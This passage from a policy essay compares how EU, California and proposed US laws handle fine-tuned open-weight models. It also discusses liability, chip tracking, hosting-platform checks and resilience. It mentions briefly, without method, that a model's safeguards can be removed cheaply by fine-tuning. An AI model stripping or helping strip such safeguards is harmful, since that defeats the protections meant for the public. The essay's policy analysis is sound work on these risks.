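The rule is meant to identify significant changes in a model's generality, abilities or systemic risk, but compute is a poor guide to them. Someone could remove a model's safeguards in an evening without becoming a provider, while a university that trained the same model for months on medieval Latin might have to document its work. But imposing full duties on every modifier would be worse, because the Commission couldn't review every fine-tune on Hugging Face. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses a modified model to commit a crime.

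California's law counts fine-tuning toward the total of 10²⁶ operations but defines a frontier developer by the compute the developer personally used or intends to use. Someone who downloads a very large model and adds a little training therefore doesn't take on the original developer's duties.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act was less clear on this point. It would have counted the original training and any "substantial modification" together, and would have applied to any organization that had trained such a model. A small group that substantially modified a large enough open-weight model might have had to publish a report on its capabilities and risks. Officials would have had 180 days to define "substantial". The heavier duties would have applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI-related spending over three years, which would have excluded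 hobbyists and probably all the internet-training startups.

### The US proposals of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills or drafts in Congress that would go much further than the state laws. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

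| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal safety standards, plus liability for harm to others |

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as a minimum that states could exceed. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

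These proposals would regulate companies, but they could also greatly affect hobbyists, who build on open-weight models. Officials might be stricter about licensing or testing open-weight models before release, because a company can't withdraw a dangerous one afterward as it could a closed model. Hobbyists would then have fewer new American models to start from. They could turn to Chinese models, as most already do. US law could stop American companies from hosting or using a Chinese model, but it couldn't easily stop Moonshot AI from publishing one in China.

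The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Congress would have to decide whether the developer of an open-weight model stays liable after someone else modifies it. Few companies will want to publish weights if they are liable for every fine-tune. But if any modification ends the developer's liability, a victim may be left with a claim against an anonymous hobbyist who has no money. A reasonable compromise would be to hold developers responsible for changes they should have expected, such as removing safeguards at low cost, but not for unusual or extensive ones.

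The same proposal would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow or how fast they increase their development resources. If that slowed American developers of closed models while Chinese companies kept publishing open-weight models, the open models could catch up without hobbyists' help.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, and Hashim and colleagues call this delay the Act's biggest problem. By the time the rules applied, people could probably have downloaded models considerably stronger than anything public in December 2026, since open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months.

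### Comparing the responses

The most direct response to cheap fine-tuning is to regulate the release of weights. A rule could require developers to test both the finished model and versions that their own staff had fine-tuned to misbehave, since strangers will try the same thing. These tests would cost a large company little compared with training, and would show what hobbyists could make of the model. The rule would not affect models already released or foreign developers who ignored it.

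Strict limits on releases would also have drawbacks. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering restrictions on open-weight models, Nvidia organized an open letter against them. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed within days, while Anthropic did not. Kryś and colleagues describe two benefits of decentralized development that restrictions could reduce. Decentralized development could keep a few companies from gaining too much power, and it could let people train models on private data without handing the data over. So far, there is little evidence of the second benefit at a large scale.

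Tracking chips is useful against well-funded groups but nearly useless against hobbyists. Data-center chips are expensive and come from a few sellers, but are still hard to track. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed, which he said he hadn't known about. Registering perhaps 100 million gaming cards would be far harder and intrude on many people who only play games. It would also achieve little, because a dangerous fine-tune may need just one card. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on memory speed and the equipment that links chips within a server, which matter much more for large-scale training than for games. They also warn that training methods with little communication could help a developer hide a large run, and call for better ways to detect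 this.

Rules for coordinators would be easy to apply. They could require projects above a certain size to name a responsible person, keep a record of their training data and test the model before publishing it. Prime Intellect, Covenant AI and Pluralis already do some of this voluntarily. The main risk is that burdensome requirements would discourage open projects from having a coordinator, so the size threshold should be high enough to exempt small volunteer projects.

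Hosting platforms can test and remove modified models that no compute threshold covers. On Hugging Face, basic automated tests on just 2,875 models would have covered half of the downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. Removing a harmful model would make it harder for casual users to find. It wouldn't erase existing copies or models built from it, as the contaminated merges on the Open LLM Leaderboard showed, and a determined group could share the files elsewhere.

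The last response is to assume that some dangerous abilities will become widely available and prepare for them. Kryś and colleagues, like other researchers, call for more work on this kind of societal resilience. It is the only response here that doesn't depend on finding the developer, and it works equally well against a hobbyist's fine-tune, a Chinese release and a stolen closed model. Open-weight models lag the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber abilities, which gives defenders some time. Software companies could use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. Six months is enough to update a web browser or a cloud service, but many hospitals and factories run equipment that takes years to replace.
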